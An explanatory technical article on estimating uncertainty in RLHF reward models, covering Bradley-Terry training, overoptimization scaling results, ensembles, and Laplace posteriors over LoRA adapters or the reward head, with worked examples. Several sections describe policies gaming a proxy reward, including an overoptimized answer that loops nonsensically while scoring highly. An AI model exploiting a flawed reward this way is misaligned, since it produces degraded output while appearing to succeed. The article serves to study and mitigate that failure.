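# Bayesian low-rank adapters and Laplace approximations for language-model reward models

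## Why a reward model needs an error bar

A reward model is a language model that grades answers instead of writing them. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y), meant to track how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a model trained to continue text into a usable assistant. RLHF requires grading far more answers than people could read, so the reward model does the grading.

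To build a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that outputs next-word probabilities with a reward head, a single row of weights that turns the model's last internal vector into a number. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift toward reward models that write out a critique, or check an answer against a rubric, before judging it. The scalar model is still the usual choice, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026).

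### Learning a score from comparisons

Annotators rarely hand out scores. They read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which gives a training example (x, y⁺, y⁻), with y⁺ the preferred answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links such choices to scores:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

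Equal scores give a 50% chance that an annotator prefers y⁺. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to make the N recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing scores from two reward models requires aligning their zero points first.

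The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on 60–75% of pairs. The small reward models in that study, trained on labels from a larger model, reached about the same accuracy on held-out comparisons.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from the policy, the language model that writes the answers, and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the policy. A larger n means more optimization, and researchers usually express the amount as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n they use log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper bound. This bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

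Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Starting from a reference policy π_ref, training searches for a policy π that earns high rewards without straying too far:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient β sets the price of straying. This objective has an exact solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, state as

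$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The exponential magnifies scoring errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point and β is 0.1, the ideal policy inflates that answer's odds against a correctly scored rival by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the more general result that the gap between training on a flawed reward and training on the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

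### Overoptimization

Raising the reward model's score improves the answers at first, but past some point the answers get worse even as the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimization, and measuring it with human judges is expensive because it takes an enormous number of labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its output, the gold reward, as the true reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They held out a tenth of these pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose output is the proxy reward. Then they optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

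Gold reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both made the decline less steep. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early, with no measurable gain in gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

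Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both grow very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 40%.

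This setup treats a model as the truth, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what they actually want.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an overoptimized answer from a policy trained for too long against a proxy reward model. The prompt asks for an example of a company that gives back to the community, but the answer names no company. It opens with some stiff sentences about donations and transparency, then falls into a loop of "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model −0.9, though the two scales may differ, so the size of the gap is not meaningful. The training curves are better evidence, because the proxy reward climbed throughout while the gold reward collapsed after a few thousand steps.

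### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Every proxy score is the true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours both high quality and large positive error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 samples then has an expected proxy score of about 2.5, of which half is quality and half is error. Gao and colleagues give a general rule that also covers unequal variances: the share of a high score that reflects real quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

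That is disappointing but harmless, since more optimization still improves quality. Quality declines only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers outside the training distribution, where the proxy score tracks the gold score less closely. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the proxy scores a very long answer highly even where extra length has stopped helping.

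A toy calculation shows how uneven scoring errors can make true quality rise and then fall as best-of-n samples more candidates. Half the candidates are familiar, with true quality 0 and a scoring error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The other half are unfamiliar, with true quality −1 and an error whose standard deviation is 2. A random pick has an average quality of −0.5. Best-of-2, with one candidate of each kind, improves that to −0.31 because the scores carry some information. Best-of-16, with eight of each kind, lowers it to about −0.8 because at least one unfamiliar candidate usually has an error large enough to give it the top score. The winner's average proxy score still rises, from 0.4 in best-of-2 to about 2 in best-of-16.

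Anyone who knew the two standard deviations could fix this by trusting the unfamiliar scores less, but a scalar reward model outputs only the score. A score of 2 might rest on hundreds of similar comparisons or on none, and the output doesn't show which. The KL penalty doesn't supply this information, because it depends on how improbable an answer is under the reference policy, not on how much data supports the score. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that developers want the policy to move away from the reference wherever the improvement is certain.

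A Bradley-Terry probability, whether 55% or 95%, describes label noise, the disagreement among annotators that would remain even if the scores were exactly right. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the scores themselves. This doubt comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it.

### Ensembles, the standard answer

One way to expose epistemic uncertainty is to train the reward model several times and see where the copies disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 copies per task, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The copies had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point for summaries of Reddit posts. But when two copies from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time.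 Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning went on, since the training comparisons had constrained the scores of ordinary answers but not those of unusual ones.

An ensemble makes a tool of that disagreement. It consists of K separately trained reward models, heads or adapters, and it reports their average along with their spread:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i(x,y), \qquad s^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

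Coste and colleagues trained five full models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the examples. When the models' rewards for an answer differ, a developer can subtract a multiple of their spread from the answer's reward before comparing it with other answers and choosing the best one.

An ensemble of K reward models requires K training runs, storage for K sets of weights, and K scores for each candidate answer. Its estimate of the spread can also be imprecise. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%. Disagreement among the members reveals only errors they do not share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models recovers the performance of the true reward if their errors are unbiased, but does not remove errors common to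 all of them.

### A posterior over a few of the weights

Bayesian statistics can give a spread from one trained model by treating the weights θ as unknown and describing them with probabilities. The prior describes how plausible different weights are before any data are seen. It is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for each weight, where λ is the prior precision. The posterior is the updated distribution after seeing the data, and is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed comparisons given the weights.

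The peak of the posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Finding it means minimizing

$$N\,L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

which is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on large weights, known to practitioners as weight decay. So a normally trained reward model already sits at, or near, a MAP estimate. What it lacks is the width of the posterior around that peak. Comparisons pin down some combinations of weights tightly and barely constrain others. When an answer's score depends on the loose combinations, weights that fit the data equally well give it different scores, and the variance of those scores is the predictive variance.

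Computing this directly for a whole language model is infeasible, because a covariance matrix over a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. The practical approach is to treat most of the network as fixed and apply Bayesian inference to a small part of it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap fine-tuning method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, provides one such part. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ of the pretrained model and trains a correction beside it, so that an input vector a produces the output

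$$W_0\,a + BA\,a$$

Here B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has low rank. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds about 98,000. Hu and colleagues tested the method on language tasks, not on reward models, but the construction does not depend on the task. Yang and colleagues trained their proxy reward models this way.

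That leaves two natural places for a posterior, the reward head and the LoRA adapters, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists both. In each case researchers typically use a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose width comes from the curvature of the loss. A posterior over the reward head covers at most a few thousand weights in a typical model. It requires one pass through the network and a matrix-vector product per answer, but it treats the internal vector that feeds the head as exact. A posterior over the adapters covers many more weights and takes more computation, but it also accounts for uncertainty in that vector.

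## Turning a trained reward model into a Gaussian posterior

The Laplace approximation starts after ordinary training has finished. Its Gaussian is narrower in directions where the training loss rises more steeply.

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the mathematics behind the Laplace approximation in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. The full covariance matrix was manageable for the small networks of the time but not for later ones. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argued that the method's reputation for heavy computation and inferior results was outdated, because researchers had found ways to estimate that matrix with much less computation. Their software library applies the method to a trained network in a few lines of code. Their experiments covered image and text models, but no reward models.

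*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to the LoRA adapters of a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The following year, Yang and colleagues applied this extension, called Laplace-LoRA, to a reward model. Newer software such as *laplax* (2025), a JAX library, still follows MacKay's basic recipe.

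### A Gaussian around the trained weights

In the i-th training comparison, the preferred answer leads the other by

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)$$

Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is the training loss with weight decay,

$$U(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\Delta_i(\theta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

whose minimum is the MAP estimate θ̂. Near that minimum, a second-order Taylor expansion replaces U with a simple bowl:

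$$U(\theta) \approx U(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\, (\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad H = \nabla^2 U(\hat\theta)$$

The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. Exponentiating −U recovers the posterior, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1}\big)$$

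where 𝒟 stands for the training comparisons. With a single weight, H is one number, and a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With many weights, H also records how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. The true posterior may be skewed or have several peaks, and the Gaussian describes only the neighbourhood of the one that training happened to find.

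The curvature has one part from the data and one from the prior:

$$H = -\nabla^2 \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat\theta) + \lambda I$$

Anyone implementing this should check the signs, because several papers misprint them. Both papers by Yang and colleagues put the minus sign outside the whole bracket instead of in front of the log likelihood, and Daxberger and colleagues make an equivalent mistake in their main text. Suppose the data contribute a curvature of 25 in one direction and 0 in another, and λ is 1. The correct variances are 1/26 and 1. The misprinted formula gives 1/24 and −1, and a variance cannot be negative. The mistake seems to be typographical, since the appendix of the 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues adds the two parts correctly. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also print the correct version,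 for a posterior over a reward head.

### What one comparison adds to the curvature

The data part of H is a sum over comparisons, and the chain rule gives each one's share. Let J(x, y) be the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ̂. It lists how much the score of answer y would change for a small change in each weight. Let gᵢ be the difference between the two answers' gradients, and sᵢ the model's probability for the recorded choice:

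$$g_i = J(x_i, y_i^+) - J(x_i, y_i^-), \qquad s_i = \sigma\big(\Delta_i(\hat\theta)\big)$$

Differentiating −log σ(Δ) once with respect to Δ gives −(1 − s), and differentiating again gives s(1 − s). The second derivative with respect to the weights is then

$$\nabla^2\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_i)\big] = s_i(1-s_i)\, g_i g_i^\top \;-\; (1-s_i)\, \nabla^2 \Delta_i$$

The generalized Gauss-Newton approximation drops the term containing ∇²Δᵢ, which leaves

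$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(1-s_i)\, g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I$$

The dropped term requires second derivatives of the whole network, which take too much computation. It can also make the curvature negative in some directions, and then H⁻¹ is not a valid covariance matrix. The Gauss-Newton sum can't have negative curvature, because every comparison adds a squared quantity with a non-negative weight, and a positive λ makes H invertible.

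*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) examines two conditions that would justify dropping the term. The first is that every residual 1 − s is zero. This would require a perfect predictor and is usually a sign of overfitting, and it would be a strange goal for a reward model because annotators often disagree. The second is that the network's output is linear in its weights, so that ∇²Δᵢ vanishes. This holds exactly for a posterior over the reward head alone. For deeper weights, Immer and colleagues treat the Gauss-Newton matrix as the exact curvature of a different model, a linearized copy of the network.

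Many papers call the same matrix the Fisher information, which is the average outer product of the log-likelihood gradient when each label is drawn from the model's own probabilities instead of taken from the recorded choice. The draw favours y⁺ with probability s, giving the gradient (1 − s)g, and y⁻ with probability 1 − s, giving −sg. The average outer product is therefore s(1 − s)gg^⊤, which equals the Gauss-Newton term.

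The empirical Fisher, a shortcut that uses the recorded labels, gives (1 − s)²gg^⊤, which can differ greatly from the Gauss-Newton term. If the model gave the recorded choice a probability of 95%, the weight falls from 0.0475 under Gauss-Newton to 0.0025. If it gave 5%, the weight rises from 0.0475 to about 0.90. In image-classification tests, Daxberger and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while Gauss-Newton tended to do better on familiar ones. Which suits reward models better would have to be tested separately.

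The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the model gives the two answers equal scores, and shrinks quickly as the lead grows:

| Score lead of the preferred answer | Predicted probability | Weight s(1 − s) | Comparisons needed to match one even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |

The last column assumes that the gradient difference g is the same in every row. Confident comparisons add little information because changing the lead would barely change the probability of the recorded choice. Raising the lead from 0 to 0.5 increases the predicted probability from 50% to 62%, but raising it from 3 to 3.5 increases it only from 95% to 97%. When a person chooses the obviously better answer, the choice confirms that the lead is large but doesn't show exactly how large.

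If training continues until the model predicts nearly every recorded choice with 99.9% confidence, the weight s(1 − s) for each of those choices drops to about 0.001. Unless the gradients grow to compensate, the data then contribute almost no curvature, and the prior determines most of the posterior.

Building H also requires the original training comparisons, which Ono and colleagues point out are often unavailable for third-party reward models.

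### From uncertain weights to an uncertain score

Because the reward is a nonlinear function of the weights, a Gaussian over the weights doesn't directly give a Gaussian over the reward. The usual solution is to replace the reward with its tangent at the trained weights:

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y) + J(x,y)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

This is linear in θ, and a linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian. The reward therefore has the distribution

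$$r(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(r_{\hat\theta}(x,y),\; v(x,y)\big), \qquad v(x,y) = J(x,y)^\top H^{-1} J(x,y)$$

and v(x, y) is the predictive variance. Splitting the data curvature into perpendicular directions shows where it comes from. If u_k is a unit vector along the k-th direction and c_k is the data curvature there, then

$$v(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\big(u_k^\top J(x,y)\big)^2}{c_k + \lambda}$$

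Most of the variance comes from the loose directions, where c_k is close to zero, so the method can flag an unfamiliar answer without any labels for it. But this works only if the unfamiliarity shows up in the gradient. An answer that misleads the reward model through the same weights as ordinary good answers gets an inflated score and a small variance.

Part of v(x, y) may also be irrelevant to ranking. Comparisons never constrain a change that raises both answers to a prompt equally, because such a change cancels out of gᵢ. Uncertainty about that shared shift still counts toward each answer's variance. When only the gap between two answers matters, its variance is

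$$\big(J(x,y_1) - J(x,y_2)\big)^\top H^{-1} \big(J(x,y_1) - J(x,y_2)\big)$$

in which the shared part cancels again. Ono and colleagues do something similar with the gap between one answer and the average of several answers to the same prompt.

Sampling usually works worse than using the tangent, even though it avoids approximating the network. It involves drawing many sets of weights from the Gaussian, running the full network with each, and measuring the spread of the scores. Immer and colleagues show why it does worse with a two-weight classifier, f(x) = 5 tanh(wx + b), trained on data that switch class at x = 0. They compared the Laplace posterior with a long simulation of the true one. The true posterior was skewed, while the Gaussian was symmetric and extended into regions where the true posterior had almost no mass. Weights from those regions sometimes gave extremely wrong predictions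 in the full network, which made the average prediction poor. The linearized model extrapolated more gently from the trained weights, and its predictions came close to the simulation's.

Linearized prediction also performed much better on several standard classification datasets. Immer and colleagues argue that this is because the Gauss-Newton matrix describes the curvature of the linearized model, so the posterior belongs to that model and predictions should come from it too. The argument also applies to reward models, although the experiments did not include any.

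A reward model used for scoring doesn't need the further approximation that a classifier uses to turn Gaussian outputs into class probabilities, since the score and its variance are the desired outputs. Computing the variance for each answer requires one gradient and one product with H⁻¹. For adapters with millions of weights, H is too large to store, so implementations use compressed forms such as Kronecker factors, which represent each layer's curvature by two smaller matrices.

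### Choosing the prior precision

The prior precision λ mainly affects the variance in directions that the data constrain poorly. In a direction with a data curvature of 25, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.038 to 0.040. Where the data curvature is zero, the same change raises the variance from 1 to 10. λ is therefore the most important setting in the method, because it largely determines how much wider the error bars become for unfamiliar answers.

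MacKay's way of choosing λ was to maximize the marginal likelihood, also called the model evidence. This is the probability of the training choices averaged over all the weights the prior allows. The Laplace approximation gives it in closed form:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \lambda) \approx -N L(\hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \log\Big(1 + \frac{c_k}{\lambda}\Big)$$

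The fit to the data, −NL(θ̂), doesn't depend on λ when the trained weights stay fixed. The squared-weight term favours a small λ, because a tight prior makes large trained weights implausible. The sum of logarithms favours a large λ, because a loose prior spreads its probability over many weight settings that would have predicted the choices badly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point:

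$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2}\sum_k \frac{c_k}{c_k + \lambda}$$

Each direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the data constrain it tightly and nearly 0 if they don't, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. If there are 500 such directions and the squared length of the trained weights is 50, λ is about 10.

The fit and the squared-weight term take little compute because together they are an ordinary training loss, as *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) notes. Most of the compute goes into the curvature. Yang and colleagues (2023) compute the Fisher matrix once and then adjust λ by gradient steps, without retraining the language model or using validation data. In a small classification example in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020),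 the marginal likelihood peaked at a prior precision of 0.13. This agreed with the likelihood of test data, and both likelihoods were lower for an overfitted network.

A developer with spare comparisons can instead pick the λ that gives the best predictions on a validation set, which Yang and colleagues also tried. Neither approach directly tests the error bars on heavily optimized answers. The training and validation comparisons usually come from the same source, so they provide little information about the loose directions where λ matters most. Daxberger and colleagues list tuning on out-of-distribution data as another option, but for a reward model that would mean collecting labels for strange answers.

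### When training stopped somewhere else

The derivation assumed that θ̂ minimizes U, but in practice it rarely does. Yang and colleagues set weight decay to zero for both their question-answering models and their reward model, so the prior entered only after training. Without weight decay, there may be no finite minimum. If a reward model can rank every training pair correctly, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards in every pair always lowers the loss further. The values of s, and therefore the curvature, then depend on when training was stopped.

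Suppose the slope of U at the trained weights is b instead of zero. Missing weight decay contributes λθ̂ to b, and unfinished training contributes whatever slope remains in the data loss. Keeping the first-order term in the Taylor expansion gives

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta - H^{-1}b,\; H^{-1}\big)$$

For a given λ, the covariance formula stays the same, but the Gaussian's centre shifts. The standard practice is to ignore this shift and keep the Gaussian centred on θ̂ to preserve the network's predictions.

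The problem is worse for the choice of λ. MacKay alternated between training the network and updating λ until both settled. Retraining a large network repeatedly takes too much compute, so current methods usually update λ for a single trained network. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows that using the marginal likelihood at weights that are not a minimum can badly distort λ. On a toy regression problem, this produced error bars wider than the overall spread of the data, and longer training didn't fix it.

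Antorán and colleagues' remedy keeps the tangent at θ̂ but finds the weights θ⋆ that minimize the loss of the linearized model, which has a single minimum. They then use ‖θ⋆‖² in place of ‖θ̂‖² when choosing λ, and alternate between the two steps until θ⋆ and λ are consistent with each other. On an image classifier with 23 million weights, this cut the test loss from 0.57 to 0.19, and a simplified version reached 0.11. The original network supplied the mean predictions in all three cases, so the whole improvement came from better variances. The remedy has a clear rationale for reward models trained without weight decay, but they tested it only on other kinds of network.

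Antorán and colleagues also describe a problem with normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant can leave the output unchanged while altering the weight penalty, so U has no minimum. They recommend a separate λ for each affected group of weights. Language models contain normalization layers, but this problem should matter less for LoRA because the pretrained matrix W₀ stays fixed, so rescaling only the adapter BA generally changes the output.

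### The original ranking survives

Under the linearized posterior, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)$$

which is the score the reward model gave before anyone computed a posterior. Best-of-n sampling with the posterior mean therefore returns exactly the same answers as before. Reinforcement learning doesn't change either. Ono and colleagues show that, with a Laplace posterior over the reward head, replacing each answer's advantage (its reward minus the average for that prompt) with its posterior mean gives back the original training update. An ensemble differs here, because its members can rank answers differently and averaging their scores can produce a new winner even without a penalty.

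Averaging the preference probability over the posterior does change the stated confidence. If the lead of one answer over another has mean Δ and variance v, a standard approximation is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

A reward difference with mean 3 and variance 4 gives a preference probability of about 87%, compared with 95% when the variance is zero. Variance moves the probability toward 50% but never past it, so the response with the higher mean reward is still the more likely to be preferred.

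Candidates can change rank when the selection rule includes the variance. Suppose a developer ranks them by their probability of beating a fixed reference answer, averaged over the posterior. A candidate with a mean lead of 3 and a variance of 16 has about a 75% chance of winning. One with a mean lead of 2 and a variance of 1 has about an 84% chance, so it ranks higher. Ono and colleagues derive the posterior probability that an answer's advantage has the wrong sign, which a training algorithm could use to give doubtful answers less weight. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from each of their reward model's scores.

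## A posterior over the reward head alone

The Laplace recipe gets much simpler when only the reward head's weights are uncertain. Let z(x, y) be an answer's features, meaning the last internal vector the network computes before the head. From here on θ stands for the head's weights alone, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top z(x,y)$$

A constant bias in the head is equivalent to the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. All weights outside the head keep their trained values. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) expresses this last-layer Laplace posterior as the product of a Gaussian over the final layer's weights and a point mass at the trained values of the earlier layers' weights.

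The gradient J(x, y) is now z(x, y), so the Gauss-Newton curvature and the tangent are both exact, though the posterior's Gaussian shape is still an approximation. The loss is convex in θ, and any positive λ gives it a single minimum. A developer who trained the head without weight decay can find that minimum by refitting the head on stored features, which is ordinary logistic regression. This avoids the trouble Antorán and colleagues found with networks whose training stopped away from a minimum.

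### The procedure

1. Run both answers of every training comparison through the network and keep their features, z⁺ and z⁻.
2. For each comparison, compute the difference gᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻ and the probability sᵢ that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice.
3. Weight each outer product gᵢgᵢᵀ by sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), add them all up, and add λI to get H.
4. Invert H once.
5. For each new answer, compute z and return the score θ̂ᵀz with the variance zᵀH⁻¹z.

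H has one row and one column per feature, regardless of the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features, it has about 17 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so it doesn't need to be compressed.

The annotators' choices affect H only through θ̂. Swapping the winner and loser of a pair flips the sign of gᵢ and turns sᵢ into 1 − sᵢ, which leaves the pair's contribution unchanged. H is essentially a weighted count of the differences annotators have looked at, with more weight on pairs whose sᵢ is close to ½.

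### A worked example

Take a reward model with two features and λ = 1. Annotators judged 100 pairs of answers that differed by one unit of feature 1 and preferred the answer with more of it 74 times. They judged only 4 pairs that differed by one unit of feature 2 and preferred the answer with more of it 3 times.

No pair differs in both features, so each weight has its own equation. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

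$$100\,\sigma(\theta_1) - 74 + \theta_1 = 0, \qquad 4\,\sigma(\theta_2) - 3 + \theta_2 = 0$$

with solutions of about 1.0 and 0.5. Without the prior, the weights would be the log odds of the choices, 1.05 and 1.10. The prior hardly moves the weight backed by 100 comparisons but halves the one backed by four.

At these weights the model predicts the choices with probabilities of 73% and 62%, so s(1 − s) is 0.197 for the first group and 0.235 for the second. The curvature matrix is

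$$H \approx \begin{pmatrix} 100 \times 0.197 + 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \times 0.235 + 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 20.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.94 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now score two new answers:

| Answer | Features | Score | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 4 / 20.7 = 0.19 | 0.44 |
| B | (0, 5) | 2.5 | 25 / 1.94 = 12.9 | 3.6 |

B has the higher score, so ordinary best-of-n would return it. But under the posterior, the probability that B is better than A is only about 56%. B's error bar is wide partly because few comparisons involve feature 2, and partly because B has five units of it, while annotators only judged differences of one unit. An answer at (0, 1) would have a standard deviation of 0.72, which grows in proportion to the distance from the origin.

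### The variance of a score and the variance of a comparison

Consider answers C = (2, 5) and D = (1, 5). They score 4.5 and 3.5, with variances of 13.1 and 12.9. Those error bars suggest that nobody knows which is better. Yet C and D differ only by one unit of feature 1, the exact difference that annotators judged 100 times. Whatever the true value of θ₂, it moves both scores by the same amount, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated:

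$$\mathrm{Var}(r_C - r_D) = 13.09 + 12.94 - 2 \times 12.99 \approx 0.05$$

The standard deviation of the gap is 0.22. Anyone who treated the two errors as independent would get 5.1.

This affects how researchers build intervals for preferences. *RewardUQ* computes an upper and a lower bound for each answer's reward, then calculates the upper bound on a preference from one answer's upper bound and the other's lower bound. With one-standard-deviation bounds, C's chance of beating D would lie between 0.2% and 99.97%. Using one standard deviation of the gap between the two rewards instead gives an interval of about 68% to 77%.

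Features shared by both answers in a comparison also cancel in training, so their weights keep their prior variance. The bias is the simplest example, and it adds 1/λ to the variance of every answer's reward. Features that encode only the prompt, such as its language or topic, behave the same way.

If the example included a bias with a prior precision of 0.01, the bias would add 100 to every variance and raise the standard deviations of A and B from 0.44 and 3.6 to 10.0 and 10.6. The variances would still differ by 12.7, but the standard deviations would be nearly equal. A developer who plans to use standard deviations should leave the bias out or measure each answer against a reference that shares the bias.

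Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, subtract a reference vector from the features because the differences in the data may span only part of the feature space. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses a similar matrix and measures the policy's average features relative to those of reference answers.

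### Choosing which comparisons to label

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) fitted a last-layer posterior to a language reward model. They used it to decide which pairs of answers an annotator should compare next, not to guard against overoptimization.

The reward model was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, so its reward head has only about 512 weights, few enough to compute the exact curvature. For each prompt, the policy wrote several candidate answers. The algorithm then used Thompson sampling, drawing one set of head weights from the posterior and taking the candidate that scored highest under those weights. It picked a rival by mixing two criteria, one favouring a high predicted chance of winning and the other favouring the most uncertain outcome under the posterior. PairRM,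 an existing reward model, stood in for the human annotator, and the new reward model was updated after every 200 comparisons.

The table gives its accuracy on held-out comparisons:

| How the algorithm picked the rival | 1,400 comparisons, mean of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance only | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Predicted chance of winning only | 59.3% | 63.5% |
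| Baseline: both answers picked at random | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Choosing pairs worked better than picking them at random, but it is much less clear that using the variance caused the improvement. Ignoring the variance when picking the second answer made no real difference with 1,400 comparisons and gave the best result with 3,500. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration helps less once the reward model has enough data. That may be right, but the larger experiment was a single run, and its random baseline did worse than the random baseline in the smaller experiment, which had less than half the data. Even the "chance of winning" rule used a posterior draw to pick the first answer, and they did not test a rule that looks for strong candidates without any posterior. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and left using the variance in policy training to future work.

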